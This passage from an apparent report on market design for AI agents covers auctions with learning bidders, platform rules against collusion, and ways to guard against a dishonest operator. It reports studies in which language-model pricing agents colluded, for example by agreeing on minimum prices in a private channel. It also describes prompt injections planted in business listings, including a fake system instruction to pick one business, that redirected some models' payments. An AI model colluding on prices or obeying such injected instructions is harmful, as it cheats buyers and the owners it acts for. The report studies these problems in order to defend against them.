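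The equilibrium is called "coarse" because the test is weak. An agent that knew both were about to bid $4.60 could bid $4.61 and gain $5.39. But regret compares the agent's results only with those of fixed bids, not with those of a rule such as "add a cent whenever the other agent is about to bid $4.60".

For every coarse correlated equilibrium, some set of no-regret algorithms converges to it. In the example, each agent could follow a schedule of these four bids as long as the other does, and switch to ordinary learning if the other stops. An operator that admits only certified no-regret learners therefore hasn't ruled out collusion.

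### Learning in second-price auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated two multiplicative-weights agents in millions of second-price auctions. The hour was worth $1 to agent A's owner and 50 cents to agent B's. If both agents bid these values, A would win and pay 50 cents. In the simulation, A won almost every auction but paid only about 27 cents on average.

This happens because B's agent stops learning before it has learned to bid 50 cents. A soon bids above 50 cents every time, and from then on every bid B could make earns nothing, so B's weights stop changing. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that A's bids end up spread evenly between 50 cents and $1, while B's cover the whole range from zero to 50 cents. The average price is therefore below B's value.

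This gives owners a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose an hour is worth 40 cents to A's owner and still 50 cents to B's. If A's owner tells its agent the truth, the agent loses. If the owner says the hour is worth $1, the agent wins at an average price of 27 cents, and the owner gains about 13 cents an hour even though the hour is worth more to B's owner.

The theorem about the single auction is still true. For any given rival bid, no bid does better than the true value. Two conclusions that people might draw from it are false:

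- **"Learning agents will end up bidding their values."** When A bids 60 cents, B loses nothing by bidding 20 cents instead of 50, so its results don't push it towards the truth.
- **"An owner should tell its learning agent the truth."** The theorem holds the rival's bids fixed, but a false report changes what the rival's agent learns to bid.

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that B still underbids if A's learning rate, meaning how strongly each result changes its weights, is at least as high as B's. If B learns strictly faster, its bids converge to its true value. Earlier work also found truthful bidding when each agent's value changes at random from one auction to the next, because every agent then wins sometimes and gets useful feedback. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller losses in real advertising markets, which have many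 bidders with varying values. The computing-time market is probably similar on most days, but auctions for a specialised machine that the same two firms want every day would be close to the model.

### Why the safer format depends on the algorithm

Kolumbus and Nisan get the opposite result for first-price auctions. They consider "mean-based" learners, such as multiplicative weights, which almost never choose a bid that has done clearly worse than another in the past. If two such agents settle into a stable pattern, the one with the higher value nearly always wins and pays close to the other's value. The losing agent, B, now misses out on profit if it underbids, because it can win at a profit whenever the winner's bids drift below 50 cents, and it learns to do so. Each owner in effect faces a second-price auction and gains nothing in the long run by lying to its agent.

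The proof assumes that the pattern settles down, which the simulations support but do not establish in general. It also covers only one item. With two advertising slots, one getting half as many clicks as the other, owners again gain by misreporting. In the resulting equilibrium, the two owners keep 89% of the total value. The auctioneer gets 11%, down from 33% in the ordinary equilibrium of a single auction.

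*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studied a different algorithm and reached the opposite conclusion about the two formats. Its agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff from each bid. The agent usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. It then updates the estimate only for the bid it made.

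Two such agents competed for an item worth $1 to each and could bid from 5 to 95 cents in steps of 5. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the average price was 95 cents under second-price rules and 24 cents under first-price rules.

To see how the low price lasts, suppose both agents bid 30 cents in a first-price auction. One tries 40 cents and starts to win every time. The other now loses, experiments, and may also reach 40 cents. Each then wins half the auctions again but pays more. Both still estimate a high payoff for bidding 30 cents, from when they shared the wins at that price, so they tend to drift back to it. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder has no reason to lower its bid, because its bid doesn't affect what it pays. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations, including the lack of a dominant strategy in first-price auctions, and found the most support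 for this one.

These are the average prices in the two studies:

| Learning algorithm and values | Competitive price | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, $1 and $0.50 | $0.50 | Close to $0.50 | About $0.27 |
| Q-learning, $1 and $1 | $0.95 | $0.24 | $0.95 |

So an operator can't call either format safer without knowing how the agents learn. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) similarly criticises platform advice based on Banchio and Skrzypacz's finding, because the finding came entirely from Q-learning experiments and may be an artefact of that algorithm.

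An operator usually can't choose its participants' algorithms, but it can control what information they receive. When Banchio and Skrzypacz told the Q-learners the lowest bid that would have won, the agents could update their estimates for every bid at once. An agent that had lost to a bid of 40 cents could see that 30 cents would also have lost, so it stopped returning to that bid. Prices in their first-price auctions rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price rules.

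A first-price auction with this feedback is a reasonable starting point for selling a single item, because it did well with both algorithms. It may not do well with language models, which neither study tested. Feedback can also help agents that remember past rounds notice and punish a rival that competes harder. The operator can reduce this risk by publishing only the winning threshold, not who bid what.

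### Adding randomness so that losers keep learning

The second-price auction fails when bidders learn with multiplicative weights, because the lower bidder gets no feedback once it always loses. Aggarwal and colleagues solve this by making the auction slightly random. They call an auction strictly truthful if bidding the true value is better than every other bid. They prove that mean-based learners converge to truthful bids in any such auction.

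One simple way to get this property is to hold a normal second-price auction 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the platform picks one of the two agents at random, draws a price uniformly at random between $0 and $1, and sells to that agent at the drawn price if its bid is at least that high.

Suppose B's value is 50 cents and it bids 30. It then misses every offer between 30 and 50 cents. A fifth of the prices fall in that range, and each would have brought an average gain of 10 cents, so the low bid costs B an average of 2 cents when the platform picks it. The platform picks B in 5% of auctions, so the expected loss is a tenth of a cent per auction, or $1,000 over a million auctions. Because this tiny loss never disappears, the learner gradually shifts its weight to the true value. Once both agents bid truthfully, an owner with a value of 40 cents no longer gains by reporting $1,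 because its agent would usually have to pay 50 cents to win.

The drawback is that an hour sometimes goes to the firm that values it less, or to nobody. Aggarwal and colleagues show that a designer can make any truthful auction strictly truthful while changing its allocations and payments as little as desired. But the smaller the random part, the longer the agents take to learn.

They also measure how much revenue the seller loses over *T* auctions, compared with a second-price auction in which everybody is truthful from the start. If the seller must use the same rules throughout, the worst-case loss grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). If it starts with a random auction and switches once to the ordinary second-price auction, the loss grows only as the square root of *T*. For a million auctions, these growth rates give about 32,000 and 1,000, before constants and smaller factors. The seller has to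 fix the date of the switch in advance, because if the date depended on the bids, agents could gain by bidding to change it.

These revenue results assume two bidders who have fixed values, never bid above those values, and learn after each auction what every bid would have earned. The proofs cover one family of algorithms, which does not include a Q-learner that updates only its estimate for the bid it made.

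### A welfare guarantee that survives learning

Some guarantees hold for every no-regret algorithm, including those that collude. The best-known guarantee is about welfare, which here means the value of the hour to whoever gets it. In a first-price auction for one item, the long-run average welfare is at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved this in 2013 as part of a more general theory of learning in auctions.

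A simpler argument gives 50% and shows why the result holds. Suppose an hour is worth $40 to A, more than to anyone else. Consider what A would have earned by always bidding $20:

- If the highest rival bid in an auction was below $20, this bid would have won and gained $20.
- If the highest rival bid was $20 or more, the bid might have gained nothing, but then the seller received at least $20.

In every auction, the gain from the fixed bid plus the seller's actual revenue is therefore at least $20. A has no regret, so its actual average gain is at least what the fixed bid would have earned. The other bidders don't lose money on average, since each could have bid zero. Welfare is the sum of all the bidders' gains and the seller's revenue, so it averages at least $20, which is half of A's value.

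To reach 63%, replace the fixed bid with a random one. Let *v* be A's value, and draw a bid *b* between zero and (1 − 1/*e*)*v* with probability density 1/(*v* − *b*). If *m* is the highest rival bid, the expected gain is at least

(1 − 1/*e*)*v* − *m*.

The seller's revenue is at least *m*, so the two add up to at least (1 − 1/*e*)*v*. A learner that does as well as every fixed bid also does as well as any random mixture of them, and the rest of the proof is the same.

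The proof assumes only that A has almost no regret, that its value stays the same over the period, and that the other bidders don't lose money on average. The others may otherwise bid however they like. Any regret A has left lowers the guarantee by that amount. With a value of $40, the bound is about $25.28, and an average regret of $2 after the first week would reduce it to $23.28. The regret condition excludes Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners. If both settle on bids of 25 cents for an item worth $1, each earns an average of 37.5 cents, although always bidding 30 cents would have earned it 70 cents.

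The bound also covers firms that bid in many first-price auctions at once, as long as, roughly, no machine is worth more in combination with others than alone. The bound doesn't guarantee the seller's revenue. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan showed that if nobody bids above their value, the welfare bound for one item improves to 81%, but the seller's revenue can still be as low as 26% of the second-highest value. In the four-bid example, welfare was perfect because both owners valued the hour equally, but the seller got less than half the competitive price.

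### Why repeated play permits collusion

The same problem affects buyers when the sellers learn. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a model market to show how repeated play makes it possible to keep prices high. Four firms sell similar products that cost them $1 per unit, and total demand is scaled to be at most one unit. If each firm does the best it can against the others in a single period, they all charge $1.33 and make a profit of 8 cents each. If they act as one monopolist, they charge $2.05 and make 20 cents each.

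A firm that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others charge $2.05 makes 34 cents in that period, a gain of 14 cents. If the others respond by charging $1.33 from then on, the firm loses 12 cents in every later period. Two periods of punishment wipe out the gain. A firm that expects this response therefore keeps its price high, and no firm has to send a message or make a promise.

Charging $1.33 in every period is also an equilibrium, so theory shows only that collusion is possible, and experiments are needed to show whether agents learn to collude. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price. The sellers punished a price cut and later returned to the high price. But such algorithms needed long training, so some economists doubted that firms would use them.

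Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed that obstacle by using language models, which need no training for the task. They gave each of two agents a record of past prices and told it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning rivals' reactions or price wars. Prices soon rose above the competitive level. When the prompt repeated the emphasis on long-run profit, the agents earned close to a monopolist's profits. Prompts that mentioned selling more by charging less led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

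Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They reset a run to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war from another run, and let the run continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the change. The main results also held with GPT-5.2 in an August 2026 version of the study.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a newer pricing game with three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Closing private channels therefore removes the easiest way to collude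 but may not be enough to prevent collusion.

### Why high prices are not proof

Anthropic interprets the matching prices as collusion, but identical prices alone are weak evidence. Perfect competition also drives sellers with equal costs and identical products to the same price. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price is above cost, and Anthropic's account of the experiment doesn't give the price level.

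Even a price far above cost can have an explanation other than collusion. Lee put four inexpensive language models into the four-firm market, with reasoning set to the minimum, and ran every market 20 times for 200 periods. When all four firms used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. Firms on GPT-5 nano captured none of it, although their prices were the least competitive. Their prices drifted above the monopoly price, and so many customers stopped buying that the firms' profits fell. A regulator who looked only at prices might mistake these firms for the most successful cartel of the four.

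Economists also disagree about whether learning algorithms that charge high prices are coordinating at all. Some algorithms may have stopped experimenting before they discovered that a lower price would be more profitable. The right remedy depends on the cause. Better feedback may fix poor experimentation, but agents that punish price cuts can use the same information to enforce high prices.

An operator can test for collusion by running a copy of the market, forcing one seller to cut its price for a few rounds, and watching the others. If they cut their own prices and later return to the old level, they are probably punishing the seller that undercut them. If they don't react, the high price may have another cause. The test isn't conclusive, because in Lee's settled mixed markets the Gemini firms responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, yet prices stayed high.

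Requiring sellers to use different models doesn't reliably reduce collusion. Across Lee's markets with two or four models, collusion was not significantly lower than in single-model markets. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

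In the mixed markets, Gemini raised prices and kept them high, but DeepSeek and Claude charged a few cents less and earned more. An operator that punished only the price leader would miss the firms that gained most.

### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

A platform usually can't forbid a high price, because an honest seller with high costs may charge as much as a colluding one. It can instead make price cuts more profitable. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies a platform that does this by giving sellers that cut prices more exposure to buyers.

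The simplest version shows buyers only the cheapest offer. Suppose two sellers in the computing-time market each have costs of $6 an hour and charge $10, and buyers want 100 hours a day at any price up to $10. Each seller makes a profit of $200 a day. If one cuts its price to $9.90, it gets all the buyers and makes $390. But the other can retaliate the next day by charging $9.80, and if the two then compete down to $6, both lose their $200 a day. So patient sellers may still charge $10.

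A stronger version also depends on past behaviour, giving a seller that cuts its price an advantage in later rounds. For example, the seller at $9.90 might keep its place unless a rival undercuts it by more than $1. The rival then has to charge less than $8.90 to win back its buyers, which makes retaliation more expensive. Whether or not the rival retaliates, buyers pay less than $10.

Johnson and colleagues show that rules of this general kind can in theory help buyers even if sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. The rules also lowered prices in simulations with Q-learning sellers, but sometimes only when they depended on past behaviour and treated sellers differently. Showing fewer offers may also hide a slightly more expensive machine that some buyers might prefer. The simulated sellers were not language models, so an operator should test such a rule with the agents it expects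 to host.

### Fines that escalate

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, tested the opposite approach, in which the platform publishes its rules against collusion and penalises firms that appear to break them. Their starting point is a condition for deterrence:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the probability that the platform detects collusion and acts, *S* is the resulting loss to the firm, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. If dividing a market brings a seller an extra $100 a day and the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty has to cost at least $400.

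In the experiment, two firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as output rose. Firms can collude in such a market by dividing it so that each specialises in one product. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs.

A program with fixed thresholds looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output in step. It could issue a warning, then fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspend the firm for a few rounds. A firm could earn credits towards a lower fine by returning to a more competitive pattern. Every round, both agents received a notice with their status, the possible penalties and instructions for recovering.

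The researchers compared these rules with no rules and with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts. They ran each condition 90 times and graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

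The written ban made no reliable difference, and firms running on GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it. Enforcement lowered the average grade for all six pairs of firms. Punishment worked better here than in the simulated town, probably in part because the program checked the market every round instead of waiting for victims to report.

The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings but only 12 suspensions, so the agents did not simply start obeying the rules. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which told firms how to recover.

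A larger concern is that the researchers' grades depended on nearly the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the program penalised. Firms might have learned to make some of both products while keeping total output low. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that, so the fall doesn't show how much buyers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds and that markets with three or more firms need testing.

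Fines also require more knowledge than rewards for price cuts do. The researchers knew every firm's costs and the demand for each product, so they could calculate what competition would look like and base the thresholds on that. The operator of the computing-time market doesn't know either. A firm with cheap access to one type of machine would specialise in it, and a program like this one might fine the firm even though specialising is efficient.

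Rewarding price cuts is probably the better rule to try first, because it requires only the posted prices and a mistaken reward does less harm than a mistaken fine. An operator could reserve fines for stronger evidence, such as messages in which agents agree on a minimum price. Basing those fines on profit, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do, would make the firms that gained the most pay the most, even if another firm had raised its price first.

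## Protecting participants from a dishonest platform operator

Every guarantee so far has depended on the operator applying the rules as written. In the earlier second-price auction, agents A, B and C bid their true values of $40, $30 and $20, so A should win and pay $30. But the operator can read the sealed bids, add one of $39 from an account it controls, and charge A $39. B and C lose either way, and A can't tell that the $39 bid is fake because a real bidder might have offered that much.

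None of the earlier checks detect this. No balance falls below zero, no money disappears, and the auction program handles the four bids correctly. If A expects the operator to cheat, A should also stop bidding its true value, because it will pay roughly whatever it bids.

### Auctions that the operator has no reason to rig

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. They call a departure from the rules *safe* if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction with different rival bids. An auction is *credible* if no safe departure earns the auctioneer more than following the rules. Inventing the $39 bid is safe and profitable, so the second-price auction isn't credible. They quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when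 the second-highest bid was much lower.

They prove that no auction in the class they study can have all three of these properties:

| Auction | Each agent sends one sealed bid | Truthful bidding is best | The auctioneer can't gain by safe cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The result covers auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and charge only the winner. It assumes that the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

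A sealed-bid auction can't both make truthful bidding the best strategy and prevent the auctioneer from overcharging the winner. Truthful bidding can be best only if the winner's price depends on the other bids, and an auctioneer who has seen every bid can then charge the highest price that some set of rival bids would justify. In a first-price auction, a bidder knows that it will pay exactly what it bid if it wins, so the auctioneer can't overcharge it.

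In an ascending auction, the auctioneer doesn't know how high A will go. Suppose it believes each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, and B leaves at $30. If the auctioneer stops there, it earns $30. If it pretends somebody else is still bidding and raises the price to $39, the chance that A stays is 11 in 20, so the expected revenue is only $21.45. A would have stayed, but the auctioneer can't know that.

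This argument requires the seller to set the most profitable reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept). If B had left at $10, raising the price to $25 would increase expected revenue from $10 to about $15.60, so the auctioneer would have a reason to cheat. Announcing a reserve of $25 from the start removes that reason, because $25 is the most profitable reserve for these values.

The theorem also assumes that the auctioneer only wants revenue. An operator that wants its own agent to win a first-price auction can tell that agent to bid a cent more than A. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller has private information about its cost, whereas an ascending auction can be. This probably applies to the computing-time market, where buyers don't know the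 sellers' electricity bills.

Learning agents give the operator another way to cheat. Telling them the lowest bid that would have won helps them learn to compete in first-price auctions, but an operator that overstates this figure could teach them to bid too much next time.

### Sealing bids before anyone can read them

An ascending auction can take dozens of rounds, which is slow if each reply comes from a language model. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes an auction that takes only two. In the first round, each agent combines its bid with a random number and sends a code computed from both. The code reveals nothing about the bid, and the agent cannot feasibly find a different bid that produces the same code. The operator forwards all the codes to all the bidders. In the second round, the agents reveal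 their bids and random numbers, and everyone can check them against the codes.

The operator can no longer invent a $39 bid after seeing A's $40, but it can still submit codes for several fake bids in advance and later reveal only the ones that help. Suppose there is one real buyer, whose value is equally likely to be $20 or $40. An honest auction with a $20 reserve earns $20. A dishonest operator submits a code for a fake $40 bid. If the buyer reveals $40, the operator reveals the fake bid too, and the buyer wins the tie and pays $40. If the buyer reveals $20, the operator keeps the fake bid hidden and collects $20. This raises its average revenue to $30.

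In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, anyone who fails to reveal a bid pays a fine to the winner. Cancelling the auction instead would let anybody sabotage it by hiding a bid. With a $20 fine, the operator in the example earns either $40 or nothing by cheating, which averages $20, so it gains nothing.

The fine needed depends on how much an hour might be worth to bidders. If no hour can be worth more than $50, a fine of $51 is always enough, because hiding a bid then costs the operator more than any winner would pay. If high values become rare quickly enough, a fine equal to the best reserve price is enough. No fine works for some distributions in which extremely high values are too common. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) handles those cases by adding more rounds.

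Ferreira and Weinberg think an online auctioneer can't be stopped from creating thousands of fake bidders, so they designed their auction to work even if it does. The main drawback is that the fine for dropping out between the two rounds also applies to an honest agent whose connection fails.

### Dividing the operator's job among validators

Commitments protect a single auction, but an operator can also drop orders, edit balances or exempt its own agents from the limits. To prevent this, several organisations can each run a validator, a program that keeps a copy of the platform's record and checks every proposed action against the rules. An action takes effect only if enough validators sign it.

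Suppose there are four validators, at most one of them is Byzantine, and an action needs three signatures. An account has $50 left, and its owner tries to spend it twice by sending two $50 orders at once. Approving both would take six signatures, so at least two of the four validators would have to sign both orders. At least one of those two would be honest, and an honest validator never signs two conflicting orders, so the platform can approve at most one of them.

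The same argument works for 3*f* + 1 validators, of which at most *f* are Byzantine, if each action needs 2*f* + 1 signatures. Any two groups of that size share at least

2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

validators, and at least one of these must be honest. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) points out that such systems also need enough honest validators to approve actions without the others' help. Here there are exactly 2*f* + 1, so the Byzantine ones can't block an action just by staying silent.

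Three validators are too few to tolerate a Byzantine one in this way. If two signatures are enough, the Byzantine validator can sign both conflicting orders, each with a different honest validator. If all three must sign, the Byzantine validator can stop the market by refusing.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that participants who exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are honest. Signatures and reliable timing relax this requirement. The protocol in *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) needs only 2*f* + 1 validators to tolerate *f* dishonest ones, but it relies on assumptions about how quickly messages arrive, which an attacker who can slow the network could break.

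### What shared verification costs

Validators also have to agree on the sequence of actions, because whether an account can afford an order depends on what came before. Usually one validator, the leader, proposes the next action and the others vote. This takes several messages that a single operator wouldn't need, but the slowdown can be small. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a file service that worked this way and was only 3% slower than a standard one.

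The larger drawback is weaker liveness. *OptiLog* (2025) explains that in its own system, late messages can stop progress but never make the record inconsistent. If two of the four validators are unreachable, nobody can trade, and buyers who were promised a refund within an hour may not get it in time. A Byzantine leader can also waste time until the others replace it, and *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) warns that several such leaders in a row can greatly increase delays.

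The limit of one Byzantine validator is an assumption. It fails if one firm secretly controls two validators, or if all four run the same program and an attacker finds a bug in it. Organisations can write their own versions of the program, but *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review of Castro and Liskov's paper of the same name, notes that developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

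Validators should be fixed code, not language-model agents. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of agents could agree on a number when none of them preferred a particular one. A single Byzantine agent made success rates collapse, mostly because the agents never settled on an answer. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that such groups can fail even when more than two-thirds of the agents are honest, although a suitable algorithm would succeed. The first study used small Qwen3 models, so stronger ones may do better, but checking a signature and a balance doesn't require a language model. If the validators are fixed code, the balance guarantee holds even if all 200 agents in the computing-time market are Byzantine.

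### A cheating host in the simulated town

The fourth study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the platform's operator cheats. They divided the ten agents of their simulated town among three organisations. Organisations A and B had three agents each, and organisation C had four, including Anchor, whose profile included an instruction to create conflict. The platform was supposed to refuse all crimes, and to punish the offender if a crime got through and somebody proved it.

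The experiment had 20 two-day runs, five in each of four conditions. In two conditions, C was the central host. It ran the only check on actions, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other two, all three organisations kept a shared record of signed actions. The town's engine carried out an action only if the other two organisations' software accepted it, and a report succeeded only if every organisation other than the accused agent's own confirmed the crime.

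C was honest in one condition of each kind. In the other, its software let C's own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log and filed a false report against a random agent of A or B every four simulated hours. These are the totals over five runs:

| Condition | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
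| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 complaints with the cheating host, which upheld none. Each of the 55 false reports led to an innocent agent being punished.

The zeros for the shared record follow from its rules. The researchers scripted the cheats, and the system never queried C about the actions of C's own agents or relied on C alone to confirm a report, so C's lies couldn't affect the outcome. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore list these results as checks on the set-up, not as hypotheses. Nobody attacked the protocol, the organisations' software or the engine, so the study doesn't show whether the system would withstand someone looking for weaknesses.

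Agents of A and B complained more to the host that ignored them, from 3 complaints on the first day to 24 on the second. The researchers had expected them to stop complaining or to strike back, but they attempted no more crimes against C's agents than under an honest host. No agent proposed removing any of C's agents, although the rules allowed it. An owner therefore shouldn't count on its agent to deal with a dishonest operator.

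The rule for admitting actions also gives each organisation a veto over the others' agents. A dishonest organisation could use it to block harmless actions, such as buying the energy that agents need to survive. The study didn't test this, because C applied the rules honestly to A and B even while cheating for its own agents. With four validators and three required signatures, a single organisation couldn't block anyone. Under the rule for reports, B and C could apparently convict an innocent agent of A by lying together, since A's own software has no part in the decision.

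One engine still carried out every admitted action. If C had controlled it, C could have carried out refused actions as well. In the computing-time market, the equivalent weak points are the bank that holds the money and the machines that provide the hours.

A ban on punching is also easier to enforce jointly than a spending limit, because a balance check depends on which purchase came first. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) explains that the rules in its shared record can't determine this order. If two parties act at the same point, the record can admit both entries and then only flag the conflict, for example as "spent twice". The computing-time market would therefore need validators that agree on the order of purchases.

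### Cheaper ways to expose cheating

The study tested only the two extremes, a log kept solely by the host and a fully shared record. Signatures would have made the false reports easy to expose even without a shared record. If every agent had signed its actions and kept its key secret, the host could still have punished innocent agents, but it couldn't have shown an outsider a signed record of their supposed crimes.

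Participants can also compare what they saw. Akbarpour and Li prove that when bidders share information after the auction, the auctioneer never has more ways to cheat undetected, and may have fewer. Publishing only the price isn't enough, because B and C may each assume that the other bid $39. If A, B and C compare their bids, they find that none of them bid $39. The operator can then blame a fourth bidder, so the bidders should be able to demand a bid signed by a verified owner. An accomplice could still supply one after the auction, unless the auction also used sealed commitments.

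An outside auditor can do this comparison without revealing the bids to competitors, and can recompute every result with a matching program that has been proved correct. But audits find cheating late, just as the SEC's findings about UBS came years after the sub-cent orders. An auditor also needs evidence that the operator doesn't control. *Cedulon* (Dogru, 2026), a draft proposal for commerce between agents, would provide signed receipts that an outsider can compare with the payment system's records.

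A published log makes it harder for the operator to change past entries undetected. The operator regularly publishes a short code computed from the whole log, for example every minute. If it later changes an old entry, the log no longer matches the codes that participants have saved. Participants have to compare codes with one another, because a dishonest operator could send different ones to different firms. The operator also still decides what goes into the log, but an agent that holds a signed receipt for a missing order can prove the omission. If the operator refuses to issue a receipt, the agent at least knows immediately that something is wrong.

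Ahmed, Toliver and Pavlova (2026), in *Cambium*, take control of the log away from the operator by having participants compute each code together. Small groups certify the entries, and at least two-thirds of a group must sign. In a group of 16, that means 11 signatures, so two conflicting certificates would expose at least six members who had signed both. Members who refuse to sign leave no such proof and can stall the system. A prototype with 8 to 256 computers produced each code in 12 to 148 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most agents.

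Cambium proves that someone committed to a record, but it doesn't check whether the record is true or put all actions in order. So it can't replace validators for checking balances. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a similar limit for signed records on the AT Protocol, a system for public social networks. The signatures show who controls a record, but each application has to decide whether a transaction is valid and keep old versions of records itself.

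### When a central host is enough

In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' study, an honest central host prevented crime as well as the shared record did. It is also simpler to run and can keep firms' orders private from one another, whereas in their shared record every organisation holds a copy of every entry. But the other organisations can't tell whether the host is honest. They can still estimate how much it would gain by cheating and how soon they would find out.

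If the operator of the computing-time market charges a flat fee and doesn't trade, it gains little from inventing a $39 bid. Orders are small, and firms that discover cheating can leave. In that case, signed receipts, a published log and regular audits are probably enough, preferably with an ascending auction or sealed commitments.

The case for validators is much stronger if the operator also buys or sells hours, or if it can confiscate deposits. Even then, a central host could match ordinary orders, while validators run by several firms approve only withdrawals, confiscations and changes to the rules. The bank that holds the money would have to require the validators' signatures too, since otherwise the operator could withdraw the money without their approval.

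## Deciding what must still be required of each agent

A platform with an honest operator, or with enough honest validators, can apply its rules exactly as written. Agents can still harm their own owners and the owners of other agents without breaking any of those rules. Suppose a seller's agent in the computing-time market invents an award for its machine and warns that a rival's machines lose data. A buyer's agent believes this and pays $45 for an hour that it could have bought elsewhere for $30, leaving the buyer $15 worse off. Every invariant still holds, because the order is under the $50 limit, the account can cover it, and the seller delivers the hour.

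The designer can remove some harms of this kind by improving the rules, but others depend on the agents, so the designer also has to decide what to require of them.

### Sales talk aimed at agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for a business, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A purchase is worth twice the average price of the items if it includes everything the customer asked for, such as two dishes and outdoor seating, and nothing otherwise. A customer who wants $20 worth of food gains $20 by buying it at that price, but loses $20 if one dish is missing.

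To test resistance to manipulation, the researchers put misleading text into businesses' descriptions. Some listed fake awards or made-up happy customers, or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others contained prompt injections, such as a fake system instruction to choose that business every time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though a strong injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and invented customers also worked on the two small models. The researchers wrote the texts themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether sellers' agents would come up with them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But an operator doesn't choose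 its participants' models, and some owners will pick a small, cheap one.

Every model also strongly favored the first offer it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, the least biased, accepted the first contractor's offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. In a real market, where some offers are better than others, this bias could hurt customers, and a seller might gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

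The bias may also explain why customers did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents talked to more unsuitable businesses, received poor offers early, and accepted them.

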